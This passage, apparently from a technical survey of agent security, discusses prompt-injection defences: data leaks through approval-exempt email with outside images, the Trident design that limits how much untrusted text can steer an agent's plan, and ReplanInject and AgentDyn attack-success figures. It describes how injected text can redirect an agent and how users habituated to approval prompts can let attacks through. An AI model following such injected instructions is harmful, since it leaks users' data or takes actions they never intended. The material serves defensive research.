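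Designers can also misjudge which actions are safe enough to skip approval. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval if it went only to the user's own inbox. But the email could contain images from outside sites, and opening it sent data to those sites. Beurer-Kellner et al. similarly warn against exempting email to coworkers. Limiting the exemption to coworkers might prevent a leak outside the company, but an attacker could still use the email to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

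### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

All these limits are easiest to apply when the user's request specifies the actions. If the user tells the assistant to deal with whatever a colleague needs, no program written in advance can contain the right steps. Xiang and colleagues point out that fixed plans can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as missing software. An agent that revises its plan can recover, but the text that prompts the revision may come from an attacker.

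Trident lets outside text affect the plan by a limited amount. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, one model writes the task's policy from the user's request and the administrator's rules. A second model reads outside text but has no permissions, and a third plans without seeing that text. The planner can ask the reader questions that have a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget:

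cost in bits = log₂(number of possible answers)

Asking whether a colleague wants a meeting uses 1 bit of the first budget, and asking which of three known suppliers sent an invoice uses about 1.58 bits. A second budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the budgets are β and σ bits, and everything outside the attacker's control stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

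This guarantee is proved but loose. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 for signals. A combined budget of only 24 bits would allow about 17 million courses of action, and a single bit is enough to select a harmful action that the policy permits. In the main tests, the budgets were also too high to have any effect, so Trident's results came from hiding the text, enforcing the policies and asking the user.

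Trident completed both ReplanInject tasks in which the user had named every action. On the 18 tasks in which the choice of actions depended on outside text, it completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. In three tasks, the agent was simply told to follow the instructions in a message. When every approval request was granted, 14% to 28% of attacks on those three tasks succeeded.

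No ReplanInject attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Anthropic's study suggests it is optimistic to assume users would do so. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and more than 90% of its requests were for the task's own actions, so users could easily get into the habit of agreeing. Trident labels the untrusted parts of each request, which may help, but its tests simulated the user's decisions and so didn't measure whether the labels help real users.

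Another benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), also requires agents to adapt their plans to what they find. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports how various defences performed on it. In *AgentDyn*'s software and shopping tasks, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time when the user had specified the task fully, but up to 77.8% when the user had left the action open. The daily-life tasks showed no such difference, apparently because the agent followed similar steps and met similar injections however the user phrased the request.

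An open-ended task such as "Do what Jane's email says" is hard to protect because it gives a policy almost nothing to check. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always tell the user's intention from the attacker's in such a case. Users can make the task easier to protect by naming the sender, the subject or the account to pay, because a policy can check those details. AgentDojo results reveal little of this problem, since only 20 of the benchmark's 97 user tasks depend on outside data.
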